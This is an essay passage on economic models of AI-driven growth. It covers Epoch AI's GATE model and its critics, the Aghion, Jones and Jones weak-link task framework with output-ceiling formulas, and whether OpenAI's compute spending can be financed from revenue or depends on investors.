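Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) tries to calculate investment instead of assuming it. In the model, investment buys compute and research, and larger training runs automate more tasks. The remaining compute runs "digital workers" that do those tasks, and the world economy reinvests part of the extra output. A single planner chooses how much to invest so that people can consume as much as possible over time.

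Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward even slightly is worth a great deal. By default, the model also projects that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI recommends using the model for its general dynamics rather than its numbers.

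Three optional settings make the simulation less extreme: developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers who lose their tasks can't move to others. Growth is then about 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, compared with a historical average of about 3%. The first two settings cut the initial investment from 24% of world output to around 15%, still far more than anyone has spent.

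*GATE* also treats the price of compute differently from the small model above. The price depends on how fast compute grows relative to the existing stock, because a larger industry has more factories. If the price is proportional to (N/K)^f, the growth rate becomes:

growth rate = constant × K^((t − 1) / (1 + f))

The loop now accelerates if t is greater than 1. Rising chip prices slow the acceleration but don't prevent it, however large f is. With t at 1.3 and f at 0.2, a company that started out growing by 100% a year would be growing by 178% a year after a tenfold increase, instead of 121%. The stricter condition, t > 1 + f, fits a year or two in which factories can't expand much, but GATE's version is more realistic over a decade.

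Critics fault GATE both for assumptions that make growth too fast and for assumptions that make it too slow. The model lets digital workers do physical work without robots, and it leaves out the time companies take to adopt new technology. But it also ignores any effect of AI on science and technology outside computing, and it doesn't allow AI to improve itself quickly without growth in the whole economy. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, praised its treatment of hardware and software but called its fixed relationship between human and AI work a significant limitation. An AI system that helps experienced staff today might replace or supervise them later.

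*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists GATE's result as an extra 30%, compared with 0.25–0.6% from economists at the OECD and 0.29% from economists at the European Central Bank.

GATE's planner matters most to whether the loop is closed. It can spend a quarter of the world's output on AI because it counts the benefits to everyone. A real developer can spend only what customers pay and investors provide, and competition passes much of the benefit to customers. GATE therefore supports the claim that automation would be worth a huge investment, but not that AI companies could finance it from their own revenue.

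Rapid progress may not need a loop through the wider economy. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes its forecast without including such a loop.

### The tasks that are hardest to automate

Economists who doubt that growth will explode often start from Aghion, Jones and Jones's paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* treats the economy as a large set of tasks that can't easily replace one another. Output then depends mainly on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve. For example, a hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs nurses and operating theatres to treat patients.

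Suppose machines can do a share b of all tasks in unlimited amounts, while a fixed number of workers move to the rest. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is below 1, then output relative to an economy with no automation can't exceed:

maximum output = 1 / (1 − b)^(1 / (1 − σ))

The table applies this formula to the values of σ that Davidson and GATE use by default, and to the extreme case in which tasks can't replace one another at all:

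| Share of tasks automated | No substitution (σ = 0) | GATE (σ = 0.61) | Davidson (σ = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2.5 times | 2.9 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.8 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 345 times | 1,000 times |

Output has a ceiling in every case until the last task is automated, but that ceiling can be very high. An economy growing toward a ceiling of 345 times its present output could grow extremely fast for decades. This is why GATE can include weak links and still produce growth above 20% when only 30% of tasks are automated.

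Weak links also affect how much AI companies earn. When machines make a product cheaper and people don't buy much more of it, total spending on it falls. In the standard example, machines made food cheaper and agriculture shrank as a share of the economy. An AI company's revenue from tasks it has already automated could fall in the same way, even as its output rises. To keep t above 1, the company would have to automate new tasks faster than the old ones lost their value.

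Aghion and colleagues also give conditions under which growth does explode. If tasks can replace one another a little more easily, with an elasticity of exactly 1, partial automation is enough. Let u be the automated share of the tasks that produce goods and v the automated share of research tasks. If η measures how strongly better ideas raise output and φ how much past ideas help to find new ones, growth explodes when:

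(η / (1 − u)) × (v / (1 − φ)) > 1

With η at 1 and φ at 0.5, automating half of each kind of task gives 2, so growth explodes, while automating a quarter gives 0.67, which is too low for that. Jones has since noted that the economist Phil Trammell found and corrected an error in the published proof, but the result still holds.

Even full automation might not be enough if new ideas become much harder to find, or if physics limits an essential process. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have become only modestly more efficient and can't improve much further. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones thinks faster growth is still distinctly possible, but expects weak links to slow it. For example, a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner's productivity has not risen in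 proportion.

The argument has gaps. Aghion and colleagues mostly assume that people invest a constant share of output. This assumption matters for AI because that share has been changing quickly. A reviewer quoted in The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* thought the treatment of saving could be stronger. The theory also can't identify the weak links in advance, and some tasks that looked safe from automation a few years ago no longer do.

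### Earnings or investors?

OpenAI describes its loop as if it were already closed. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) argues that better technology improves the company's economics, which pays for further progress. An earlier OpenAI post, *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), adds that wider use brings in revenue and shows the company how much demand to expect.

Friar has good evidence that OpenAI is getting more from its compute. On a public benchmark, the company's first custom chip, Jalapeño, produced more output per kilowatt than the commercial systems it was compared with. On a coding index, GPT-5.6 Sol set a new record with 54% fewer output tokens than another leading model. Friar expects such savings to increase total use of AI, because more work becomes worth doing. In the small model, these are gains in efficiency, and they help finance growth only to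 the extent that competition doesn't force OpenAI to pass them on to customers through lower prices.

The post, published on 25 August, gives no figures for revenue, losses or funding. That quarter, investors' money paid for more than half of OpenAI's spending. On 20 August, according to Sacra, Friar told employees that the planned stock market listing was "a milestone, another fundraise".

However, investors lend to AI companies or buy their shares because they expect high earnings later, and their best evidence for that is current sales. Each dollar of revenue growth can therefore bring in several dollars of investment. This speeds up the loop while sales are rising, but also makes a disappointing quarter more damaging.

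OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* says the company limits this risk by committing capital in stages, as real demand appears. But it also says that capacity sometimes runs ahead of use and that the best compute requires commitments years in advance. Demand can change in much less time.

If new investment stopped, Anthropic could keep running on its revenue and reserves, but its sales would have to keep rising for it to meet its growing compute commitments for long. OpenAI would have to cut its adjusted costs by more than half or more than double its revenue before its cash ran out.
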